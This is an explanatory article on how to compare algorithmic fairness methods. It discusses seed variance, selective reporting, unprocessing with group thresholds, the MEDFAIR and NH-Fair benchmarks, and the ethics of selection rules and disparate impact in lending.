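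The German result may reflect the dataset more than the methods. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, the ordinary model had a parity gap of 12.2 points both on Adult by race and on German by age. Over ten trials with different data splits and seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 points on Adult and 6.0 on German, which has only 1,000 people. That much noise would make real differences between methods hard to detect. The benchmark also has no validation set, so a search for the best models on German will pick out lucky ones from every method.

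When several methods have similar trade-offs, people can use other criteria to choose between them. On a larger census dataset, DiffDP trained in 6 minutes 50 seconds, about as fast as the ordinary model, while HSIC took just over 10 minutes. Ganesh and colleagues also measured the share of people who would get a different prediction from another, similarly accurate model. On Adult, the share was 17% for ordinary models, 28% for HSIC, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for adversarial training.

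Post-processing methods are also sensitive to small changes in the data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested two of them on slightly altered versions of the same datasets, and which one was more stable depended on the benchmark. With logistic regression on heart disease data, the equal opportunity gap after threshold adjustment ranged from 3 to 25 points across these versions. The study found no training settings that were fair everywhere.

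### The best of many noisy runs

Suppose two equally good methods both average 85% fairness, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. A team trains the rival method once and its own method ten times, then reports its best run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 89.6%. The team's method will appear to win in 10 out of 11 such comparisons, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest and ten of them are the team's own.

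Giving both methods ten runs removes this advantage, but taking the best run still favours the method whose results vary more. If the rival's standard deviation were 6 points, its best of ten runs would average 94.2%. Comparing each method's average over all ten runs avoids both problems.

The usefulness of the lucky run depends on where the luck came from. If it came from a small test set, the model will probably look less fair on new people, as happens when validation and test results disagree on BIOS. If it came from training, the model really is fairer and worth keeping, but the next run of the same method will probably be less fair.

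The random seed used in training can greatly affect measured fairness. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, retrained a speech recognition model with different seeds and different amounts of audio compression. They measured the gap in word error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups, relative to the overall error rate. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression explained about 90%.

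Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal how much results varied between seeds. Across six seeds, the error rate varied by only 0.04 points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from sampling became nine times smaller, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. More training data reduced the seed's influence relative to compression. The seed mattered more than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, but in only six with 960 hours.

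They also calculated how large a difference has to be before it means anything. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so it should exceed

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

to be clearly more than chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two methods, the standard formula gives about $15.7\,\sigma^2/d^2$ runs of each.

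The ordinary model's fairness on four-group BIOS had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across runs. If debiased models varied as much, single runs of two methods would have to differ by about 8.3 points before chance variation became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a true difference of 5 points would take six runs per method, and detecting one of 2 points would take 36, so the usual five runs are too few to detect most of the differences between adversarial methods on that dataset. These numbers are rough because five runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

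Retraining a model can also change the result of a fairness audit. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), retraining a small neural network with a new seed changed 6 of its 60 fairness verdicts and between 3.4% and 8.0% of its individual decisions, depending on the dataset.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compared four methods and found that seed variation was small relative to the differences between methods on every dataset except Communities & Crime, which has only 400 test examples. A few runs may be enough when the dataset is large and the methods differ a lot.

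### Selective reporting

A researcher who runs ten independent tests on equally good methods, each with a 5% false-positive risk, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If the researcher reports only that test, readers can't tell that the others were run. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for choosing the few seeds that make a proposed method look better than its baseline. The paper is about private learning and doesn't accuse anyone of seed hacking, but the same thing could happen in fairness research.

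The choice of random seed is not the only one that can change a fairness result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes choosing whichever measure makes a model look fair from reporting selectively within one measure, which it treats as a form of p-hacking. Even with one measure, a model's score can depend on how researchers define the groups and which people they include. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) evaluated the same model in 28 ways and got very different equalized-odds gaps. It recommends a multiverse analysis, which reports the results of all reasonable choices together.

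Confidence intervals can help by showing how uncertain a whole trade-off curve is. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) estimates the smallest unfairness possible at each level of accuracy $\psi$:

$$\tau^*(\psi) = \min_h \; \text{unfairness}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{accuracy}(h) \ge \psi.$$

The method trains a single network that can produce the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness, then puts an interval around the curve to account for limited data and imperfect training. A model inside the interval may look worse than the estimated curve and still be as fair as possible for its accuracy.

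Other papers study the best achievable frontier. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, derive limits on how far a finite-sample estimate can be from the true frontier, and these limits hold along the whole frontier. They also show that limited data can affect one group more than another. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier. In some cases where the data show that a yes-or-no algorithm is off the frontier, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

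These intervals and bounds are useful for judging one model against what is possible, but repeated runs are needed to show whether one debiasing method would beat another if both were trained again.

### What a claim of superiority needs

Anyone claiming that one method is better than another should first fix the fairness measure and the selection rule. Both methods need the same tuning budget, and the tuning should include ordinary training settings such as the learning rate. Tan and colleagues warn that holding these settings fixed across methods can bias a comparison. Each method also needs enough runs to estimate the average and variation of its results.

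The comparison should cover several datasets, since only separate datasets count as independent evidence. Fifty runs on the German dataset show how a method behaves there, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves on other data. Even the eight tasks used by Chen and colleagues overlap, since they come from only five datasets.

A rank test shows how much evidence a league table requires. For 17 methods and eight tasks, the Nemenyi test that Zong and colleagues used for selection rules has $q \approx 3.46$, and the required difference in average rank is

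$$3.46 \times \sqrt{\frac{17 \times 18}{6 \times 8}} \approx 8.7.$$

Two methods would have to be almost nine places apart in a ranking of 17 for researchers to distinguish them. Researchers would need about 68 independent tasks to distinguish methods three places apart.

Comparing just two methods, chosen in advance, is much easier. If they were equally good, each would win on a given dataset half the time. With eight datasets, a method has to win on all eight to be significantly better at the 5% level, because seven wins give $p = 0.07$. With 11 datasets, it has to win on at least ten ($p = 0.01$). The evolved weights pass this test against the formula weights when the measures are accuracy and demographic parity.

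## Does any debiasing method beat a well-tuned ordinary model?

One of the oldest debiasing methods may be as good as any on some kinds of data. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on tables of personal data and compared them with a simple recipe: take the single most accurate model and give each group its own threshold. At every level of fairness, the recipe matched or dominated every method they tested. (Hardt was also one of the three researchers who proposed the threshold method in 2016.)

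They measure fairness by the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) between the two groups that differ most. The FPR is the share of negative cases that the classifier labels positive.

### Two problems with earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier papers often required thresholding to achieve exact equality between groups while allowing the rival method a small gap. The loan example shows how much this matters. Its most accurate rule is right 75% of the time. The TPR and FPR are 90% and 10% in group A, and 60% and 40% in group B, a gap of 30 points in each rate.

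To close that gap completely, the bank has to judge group A as inaccurately as group B. Its most accurate option is to accept a random 62.5% of A's safer applicants and 37.5% of the riskier ones. Both groups then have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, and accuracy falls to 60%. If the bank may leave a gap of 10 points, accuracy can reach 65%. A rival method with a 10-point gap and 63% accuracy would therefore be more accurate than thresholds that close the gap completely, but less accurate than thresholds that leave the same 10-point gap.

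Finding the best thresholds for a given allowance is harder than finding them for exact equality, and popular software didn't support an allowance. Cruz and Hardt wrote the task as a linear program. Each group has a set of TPR and FPR combinations that thresholds, or random mixtures of thresholds, can reach. The program picks one combination per group to minimize total error, provided no two groups differ by more than the allowance on either rate. Solving the program usually takes a few seconds.

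The other problem is that methods start from different models. A new method may look better because its underlying model predicts better, and people then attribute the improvement to the part that handles fairness. Unprocessing separates the effect of the underlying model from the effect of the fairness method.

### How unprocessing works

Many debiased classifiers still compute a score for each person before making a decision. Unprocessing keeps these scores but resets the thresholds to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose model A, an ordinary model, has 82% accuracy and a fairness gap of 25 points, while model B, a debiased one, has 79% accuracy and a gap of 8 points. Neither is better on both measures.

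1. Unprocess B. For each group, choose the threshold that makes the most correct decisions from B's scores. The result, B*, might have 81% accuracy and a gap of 22 points.
2. Compare A with B*. Neither is now under a fairness constraint, so accuracy alone can rank them, and A is ahead by one point.
3. Adjust A's thresholds until its gap is also 8 points. If the adjusted model has 80% accuracy, it dominates B.

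Let $\pi_r(f)$ be the most accurate classifier with a gap of at most $r$ that can be made by setting thresholds on model $f$'s scores. Post-processing A to B's gap of 0.08 gives $\pi_{0.08}(A)$, and unprocessing B gives $\pi_\infty(B)$, which has no limit on its gap.

Step 2 doesn't guarantee the result of step 3, because a model could have better scores overall and still lose more accuracy than the other model when the gap has to shrink. Cruz and Hardt used pairs of real models to test whether the order holds. From 1,000 models that predict income, they chose the one with the highest validation accuracy as A and the one with the highest average of accuracy and fairness as B. On the test set, A was more accurate and B was fairer. After unprocessing, A was still more accurate, and its threshold curve matched or beat B's at every gap. Other pairs gave the same result.

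Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that match the actual probabilities in every group. For example, a score of 70% means a 70% chance of being positive, whichever group the person is in. With such scores, if both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate threshold is 50% for everyone.

### The 11,000 models

The main experiment used US Census survey data for five prediction tasks: income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and moving house. Each task had data on 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and the groups were the four largest racial categories. Cruz and Hardt combined four learning algorithms with five debiasing methods wherever the software allowed, which gave 20 combinations including the ordinary models. They trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per task. They also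 repeated all five tasks with only two groups and added a health survey, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

For each task, they unprocessed every model, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and fit its thresholds on the validation set for each allowance, in one-point steps. On the test set, these adjusted versions of a single model matched or dominated the other models in all 11 comparisons, where "matched" means any rival's lead fell within the 95% confidence interval. This is a demanding test on the Census data, but the intervals were wide on the health survey, which has 49,075 people, so the agreement there is weaker evidence.

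An ordinary model was the most accurate on the income and insurance tasks. On the other three, the most accurate model came from a debiasing method and ranked first only after unprocessing. All five of these models used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. Six of the 20 combinations used it, one ordinary and five debiased. If all six predicted equally well, the ordinary version would rank first on about one task in six, so its ranking first on two of five is no sign that debiasing improved accuracy. Cruz and Hardt also suggest that some debiasing methods benefited from extra computation, since one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

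### Why thresholds should win, and when they don't

The result has a theoretical basis. Suppose each score is the true probability that a person with those features, in that group, is positive. Thresholds on these scores, with random choices where needed, can then match or improve on the TPR and FPR that any other classifier using the same information produces in each group. So thresholds applied after training can achieve whatever a debiasing method achieves during training. A theorem in the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues extends this to imperfect scores. If the scores are close to the true probabilities in squared error, the best thresholds perform nearly as well as the best possible classifier under equalized odds.

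*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* cites a 2023 result that post-processing performs as well as building fairness into training if the base model is *multicalibrated*. A multicalibrated model's probabilities are right on average within many overlapping subsets of people.

The guarantee fails when the base model is far from the best possible predictor. Cruz and Hardt cite counterexamples that Woodworth and colleagues constructed in 2017. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model can use only one of two features. The first sorts applicants exactly as in the loan example, so it is 90% accurate in group A and 60% in group B, or 75% overall. The second is 74% accurate in both groups, with a TPR of 74% and an FPR of 26%.

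The most accurate model uses the first feature, but setting its thresholds to satisfy equalized odds reduces its accuracy to 60%. A method that accounted for fairness during training would use the second feature and keep 74%. Unprocessing also ranks the two models wrongly, putting the first ahead by 75% to 74%. A model that could use both features would avoid the problem, because its scores would be at least as informative as either feature alone.

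Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their models. They suggest that gradient boosting gets close to the true probabilities on tables like these.

### Where the result may not apply

The experiments cover only equalized odds. A threshold curve that is best for one fairness measure can be poor for another, and some applications need to satisfy several at once. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a post-processing method that limits up to four kinds of disparity together, with a target of 5 points each. On the data used to fit the adjustment, the method meets those targets or relaxes them slightly when they conflict, but meeting them is harder on new people.

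Applying a different threshold to each group requires knowing each person's group at decision time, so a lender that can't collect or use applicants' race can't use this approach. A debiasing method that performs worse may still be the best one available to that lender.

The thresholds have to be set from data, and small datasets make this unreliable. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the threshold tool from Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, to eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to education. Thresholds reduced the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the ordinary model's gap exceeded 20 points, but widened it in three of the four where the gap was below 5 points.

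Narla fitted the thresholds on the same data used to train the models, and a model's scores look more reliable on its training data than on new people. Each of the five failures among the large gaps became an improvement when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on separate data. Cruz and Hardt had separate validation sets of over 100,000 people for every Census task, whereas one of Narla's datasets has 6,172 people in six racial groups. Narla didn't test any rival method, so the study shows when thresholds are unreliable but not whether another method would do better.

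Cruz and Hardt left text and images for future work. The *FairLib* and *Fair Enough* comparisons of text classifiers don't report results for group-specific thresholds, so they don't show whether any debiasing method beats an ordinary model with such thresholds on text. MOJI, the tweet dataset, would make a good test. If an ordinary model only adds a fixed amount to the mood score of every tweet in one dialect, a separate threshold for each dialect would remove the bias completely. If relying on dialect has also made the model worse at telling happy from sad tweets within a dialect, thresholds can't repair that.

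Findings from tabular data may not carry over to images. Zong and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that conclusions about debiasing simple models on tabular data did not hold for deep networks on images. Making those networks perform more equally across groups usually lowered performance for the better-off group, and often for both groups.

### Ten medical datasets

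In MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models to compare ordinary training with ten other algorithms on medical images. Some of the ten target fairness directly, by balancing the groups, using adversarial training or separating useful information from group information. Others come from *domain generalisation*, which tries to make models work on new kinds of data and needn't aim at fairness.

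Zong and colleagues found that no method significantly beat ordinary training on overall AUC, the worst-off group's AUC or the gap between groups. The same was true when they tested the models on images from different sources, such as chest X-rays from another hospital, though some methods that had ranked above ordinary training fell below it on the new images.

This is weaker than a finding that the methods are equally good. With 11 methods and the 20 pairs of dataset and attribute that the paper lists, the Nemenyi test has $q \approx 3.22$, and two methods must differ in average rank by about

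$$3.22 \times \sqrt{\frac{11 \times 12}{6 \times 20}} \approx 3.4$$

places before the difference is significant. A modest but real advantage could easily go undetected.

The most promising method was SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training to find a solution that small changes to the weights don't disturb. It ranked first on overall AUC and on the worst-off group's AUC, on both familiar and new data. Zong and colleagues suggest that SWAD, a domain generalisation method, does well because it makes no assumptions about groups. A method built for one cause of bias, such as unequal group sizes, can fail when a dataset also has wrong labels or misleading correlations. They also note that methods like SWAD can improve results for every group and still widen the gap if the better-off group gains more.

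### The fairness-without-harm benchmark

NH-Fair, the 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues, tunes the ordinary model more thoroughly. It tests 13 methods on seven image datasets. For each method and dataset, the team searched 100 to 200 combinations of settings, including the optimizer and learning rate, and averaged the results over five runs. The work took more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors.

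Model selection first picks the ordinary model by its distance to the optimal point (DTO), computed from the two groups' accuracies. It then applies the no-harm test, which places each debiased model in one of four zones. The table again uses an ordinary model that is 90% accurate for the advantaged group and 80% accurate for the disadvantaged group.

| Zone | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Example | Model picked within the zone |
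|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Better | Better | 91%, 84% | Smallest accuracy gap |
| Sub-optimal | Worse | Better | 86%, 85% | Smallest accuracy gap |
| Degradation | Worse | Worse | 88%, 79% | Closest to the ordinary model |
| Unwanted | Better | Worse | 92%, 78% | None |

The rule selects from the first zone in the table that isn't empty, starting with the optimal zone. A model in the optimal zone can have a larger gap than the ordinary model. For example, a model with 95% and 82% would count as optimal, although its gap is 13 points and the ordinary model's is 10.

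The next table shows how often each method's selected models fell in each zone on the test set. The last column counts the datasets on which the validation and test zones matched.

| Method | What it does | Optimal | Sub-optimal | Degradation | Unwanted | Same zone on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Randomly alters training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| FSCL | Pulls together images of one class across groups | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 of 7 |
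| Bias Mimicking | Samples so that every class has the same mix of groups | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 of 7 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 of 7 |
| LAFTR | Hides the group from an adversary | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 7 |
| Resampling | Balances the groups in training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 7 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 7 |
| MCDP | Penalises local differences between groups' scores | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 of 7 |
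| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the group with the higher loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 of 7 |
| Decoupled | Trains a separate classifier for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 7 |
| OxonFair | Adjusts decisions after training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| GapReg | Adds a fairness gap to the loss | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 of 7 |
| FIS | Adds training examples expected to improve accuracy and fairness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 of 7 |

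(OxonFair has only six datasets because it doesn't support the seven-class task.)

Excluding RandAugment, the selected models improved results for both groups in 22 of 83 cases and worsened them for both in 39, so most of these methods offered no reliable gain over the tuned ordinary model. Their validation results were also unreliable. For GapReg and DFR, the zone seen in validation held on only two of seven datasets.

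The ordinary model is much easier to beat on some datasets than on others. On Waterbirds, ten of the 13 methods were more accurate than the ordinary model, but on CelebA only two were. Waterbirds has no demographic groups. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show a bird against its usual background, a pattern that doesn't hold in the test images. MOJI has a similar mismatch between training and test data, and Tan and colleagues warn that such datasets may make debiasing look easier than it is.

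### What random augmentation achieved

RandAugment is the exception in the table. It applies random rotations, shifts and similar changes to the training images to make them more varied. Tan and colleagues excluded changes of colour, which could alter skin tone. The results below are AUCs for the two skin-disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, and accuracies for the others. Each cell gives the ordinary model first and RandAugment second.

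| Dataset | Task | Groups | Overall (%) | Worse-off group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 86.57, 86.72 | 83.76, 83.89 | 6.76, 6.80 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 92.75, 93.19 | 91.78, 92.19 | 2.26, 2.34 |
| FairFace | Ethnicity | Gender | 66.76, 68.37 | 66.34, 67.69 | 0.87, 1.44 |
| Facet | Visible face | Gender | 67.55, 67.83 | 64.25, 64.94 | 4.31, 3.78 |
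| HAM10000 | Malignant lesion | Age | 88.35, 89.09 | 84.68, 84.67 | 4.11, 4.99 |
| Fitz17k | Malignant lesion | Skin type | 89.74, 91.29 | 88.39, 90.15 | 2.92, 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 85.63, 86.09 | 84.20, 84.52 | 2.87, 3.14 |

Augmentation raised overall performance on all seven datasets and the worse-off group's performance on six, but it widened the gap between groups on five. It therefore improved both overall performance and fairness on six datasets if fairness means the worse-off group's performance, but on at most two if fairness means a small gap.

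Most of the gains are also small, and only those on FairFace and Fitz17k are clearly larger than the variation between runs. A method no better than the baseline would have a 1 in 128 chance of beating it on all seven datasets. With 13 methods compared, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is very roughly 10%.

RandAugment, the method that most consistently beat the tuned ordinary model, doesn't use group labels and wasn't designed for fairness. It is a form of ordinary training with more varied images than the baseline, which used only random horizontal flips.

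A wider choice of optimizers could also have made the ordinary model stronger. The main search covered only SGD and Adam. When Tan and colleagues tried two more on ordinary models, AdamW reached an AUC of 91.4% on Fitz17k, with 90.5% for the worse-off group, slightly better than RandAugment on both. On Waterbirds, Adagrad reached 87.8% accuracy, against 86.1% for RandAugment. The debiasing methods might also have improved with these optimizers, but the main search clearly left room to tune the ordinary model further.

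### Different measures and different selection rules

The zones depend only on each group's accuracy or AUC. MCDP looks much better on equalized odds, beating the ordinary model on all seven datasets. On CelebA it raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9% to 89.6%, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%. On Facet, Fitz17k and Waterbirds it beat the ordinary model on both equalized odds and overall performance. GapReg, which never reached the optimal zone, improved equalized odds on six datasets.

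Some of the highest equalized-odds scores may be misleading, including those of MCDP and OxonFair, which both scored above 99% on HAM10000. About 86% of the images in the two skin-disease datasets are benign, and a model that labeled nearly every image benign would score close to 100% on equalized odds. It could still have a high AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the classification threshold.

OxonFair, the benchmark's nearest equivalent to the threshold method, improved equalized odds on three datasets and worsened it on the other three. This suggests that adjusting a model's decisions after training isn't always the best method for images. It doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt, because they fitted thresholds directly to equalized odds, while the benchmark chose OxonFair's models by the accuracy gap between groups.

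The two selection stages can also skew the comparison. DTO picks an ordinary model that performs well for both groups, while the no-harm rule often picks a debiased model for its small gap, even when a more accurate one is available. Tan and colleagues report results for RandAugment and GroupDRO with every choice, including that of the ordinary model, based on the highest overall validation performance. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method beats the ordinary model on the test set.

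| Method | Selection | Better overall | Worse-off group better | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | The benchmark's two rules | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GroupDRO | Highest performance for both | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| RandAugment | The benchmark's two rules | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| RandAugment | Highest performance for both | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

On HAM10000, GroupDRO does worse than the ordinary model on all three measures under the benchmark's selection rules, but better on all three under the common rule. This reversal is within the noise, since both methods' AUCs vary by about two points or more between runs, but the counts across datasets also shift in GroupDRO's favor under the common rule. The choice of selection rule explains part of GroupDRO's poor results, but not RandAugment's lead in performance.

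NH-Fair's rules are reasonable for someone who already has a good model and wants to know whether a debiasing method can narrow its gap without hurting anyone. They are less suitable for deciding which training method is better overall. MEDFAIR used the same rule for every method and still found no significant winner, so the difference in rules probably doesn't fully explain NH-Fair's negative results.

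A Nemenyi test is also less sensitive on NH-Fair than on MEDFAIR. With 13 methods, including the ordinary model, and seven datasets, two methods must be almost seven places apart in average rank for the difference to be significant. The zone counts are therefore more informative than the absence of significant differences.

### Large vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. These models weren't trained on the specific tasks, but they had learned from far more varied data than the ordinary models, which might have made them fairer. The next table shows accuracy and the accuracy gap, each averaged over the five non-medical datasets. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

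| Model | Size | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary model | 0.01 | 79.9 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 68.2 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34 | 70.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 77.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 78.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 67.3 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 75.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 74.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 | 76.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 78.7 | 5.1 |

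Within each family, the largest version was more accurate than the smallest, but the gap shrank only for Gemma. These results are averages, and accuracy differed widely between tasks. The largest model from every family was at least four points more accurate than the ordinary model on UTKFace but less accurate on CelebA, where the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA did worse than chance at recognising wavy hair. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models.

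Debiasing had mixed effects on CLIP, a smaller model that matches images with captions. On CelebA, the SFID method reduced CLIP's accuracy gap only from 16.0 to 13.7 points and lowered its accuracy from 74.1% to 72.1%, but it improved the equalized-odds score from 83.7% to 95.7%.

For vision-language models, the wording of the question can also change a comparison. Tan and colleagues asked the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 about wavy hair in three ways. With the original question, the accuracy gap between men and women was 1.8 points. With one rewording, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.8%, but the gap grew to 23.6 points. Most of the other models and tasks they tried were less sensitive to wording.

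## What should decide which selection rule is used?

No experiment can settle which selection rule is right, because every rule reflects a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for fairness. In the invented example, moving from Y1 to Y2 loses 6 points of accuracy and gains 16 of fairness, and moving from Y2 to Y3 loses another 15 and gains 15. The highest-accuracy rule selects Y1, the highest-fairness rule selects Y3, and choosing the fairest model above a 70% accuracy floor selects Y2. The floor excludes any model below 70% accuracy, however fair it is, and gives no credit for extra accuracy above that level.

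The selection rule also affects who bears the loss, which the two scores don't measure. In the loan example, raising B's TPR gives loans to 15 more people who will repay and 22.5 more who won't, so the bank loses money and the defaulters end up with debts they can't pay. Lowering A's TPR denies loans to 15 people who would have repaid.

The first option has higher accuracy because accuracy counts a wrongly refused repayer and a wrongly accepted defaulter as equally bad. But if a default costs the bank 1.4 times what it earns from a repaid loan, raising B's TPR costs the profit on 16.5 repaid loans, compared with about 12.7 for lowering A's. A bank that measured performance by profit would therefore lower A's TPR.

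### Diagnosis, scarce places and dangerous errors

When a hospital uses a classifier to read scans, a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another. How well the classifier works for each group therefore matters more than the gap between groups, which is a reason to pick the model that does best for the worst-off group, as minimax Pareto selection does. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues similarly recommend measuring each group's own score if the main concern is how well each group does, and measuring gaps or ratios if the main concern is the difference between groups.

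The objection to minimax is that it gives the worst-off group absolute priority. Among the three invented models, with group AUCs of 92 and 78, 89 and 83, and 86 and 84, minimax selects the third. Compared with the second model, the worst-off group gains one point and the other group loses three. A softer rule uses a generalised mean of the groups' scores with a negative power. Han and colleagues mention a toxic-comment detection competition that used a power of −5. With that power, the second model scores 85.7 and the third scores 85.0. The third scores higher only at powers below about −23.

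Scholarships are different because the number of places is fixed, so giving a place to one applicant takes it from another. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 40 places, and 60 from group A and 30 from group B would succeed. Demographic parity gives each group 20 places. A perfect selector could fill them all with people who would succeed, so parity need not waste any places. But qualified applicants from group A would have a 33% chance of a place, against 67% in group B. Equal opportunity would give every qualified applicant a 44% chance, with about 27 places for A and 13 for B. With 80 places, parity would also admit 10 people from B who would fail, while 20 qualified people from A missed out.

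The case for parity is strongest when there is good reason to distrust the record of who "would succeed". Parity doesn't use that record, so bias in the record can't distort it. If the record is sound, giving equally qualified people such different chances is hard to justify.

Where errors are dangerous, a performance floor makes sense, but it should limit the dangerous kind of error, not just set a minimum overall accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate and treats all groups identically. Requiring a TPR of at least 90% excludes that model, but a model that finds 45 of the 50 cases still passes, even if the five it misses are all the cases in a small group. Applying the floor to each group would exclude this model too. With only five cases in the small group, though, a model would have to find all five to reach 90%, so whether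 it passed would depend largely on luck.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, give a practical argument for setting a limit on performance loss rather than on unfairness. A lender may not know what difference in risk scores between groups is acceptable, but it can easily state an acceptable default rate. This argument is convincing when the limit comes from the lender's actual costs, but less convincing when the lender adopts its current model's performance as the limit, because it may never have checked whether it needs that level of performance.

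### The levelling-down objection

Critics of equality as a goal question whether levelling down, which narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off, can be an improvement in any respect if it benefits no one. If they are right, a smaller gap has no value in itself, and researchers should look only at how well each group does.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. Taking loans away from 15 creditworthy people in group A makes the outcome more equal but harms them, and an egalitarian can hold that this harm outweighs the gain in equality. Some egalitarians add that equal treatment matters for people's standing. Few people would accept a voting system that counted one group's ballots less reliably, even if fixing it meant somewhat more errors in counting everyone else's.

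Some apparent cases of levelling down do help someone. If applicants from both groups bid for the same houses, refusing a loan to one bidder helps another. A hospital that won't use a skin-cancer detector until it works on dark skin gives the manufacturer a reason to improve it, although patients with light skin go without it in the meantime.

These replies justify giving some weight to a gap, but not selecting by the gap alone. The first reply even depends on counting the harm to group A. Anyone who selects by a gap should therefore also compare each group's rates with those of the ordinary model, as fairness-without-harm selection does.

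### Less discriminatory alternatives in US lending

For decades, US law imposed a form of constrained selection on lenders. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a lending practice could be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) sets out the test that courts and agencies applied under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act.

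1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that still serves that need?

The third step amounts to choosing the model with the smallest disparity among those that perform well enough. Neither agencies nor courts had set a numerical threshold for "well enough". Under the official commentary on ECOA's regulation, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means.

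Coston and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. Many models can have nearly the same overall performance and still differ widely in their predictions for individuals, and therefore in their disparities. The researchers call the models within a chosen loss tolerance the *set of good models*, and search it for the smallest disparity:

$$\min_f \; |\text{disparity}(f)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss}(f) \le (1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\text{current model}).$$

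If $\delta = 0.01$, the alternative's loss may be at most 1% higher than the current model's. If the search finds a model with a much smaller disparity, the current model becomes hard to defend as a business necessity.

They tried this on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using records from a Florida county, they searched simple models based only on age and number of prior offences, with a tolerance of 1%. The table shows the average risk score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

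| Defendants compared | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger disparity than any good model on all three measures. But no good model eliminated the disparity in the last two rows, so eliminating it would have required giving up more accuracy than the tolerance allowed. The data also leave out people who remained in prison, which could affect both the losses and the disparities.

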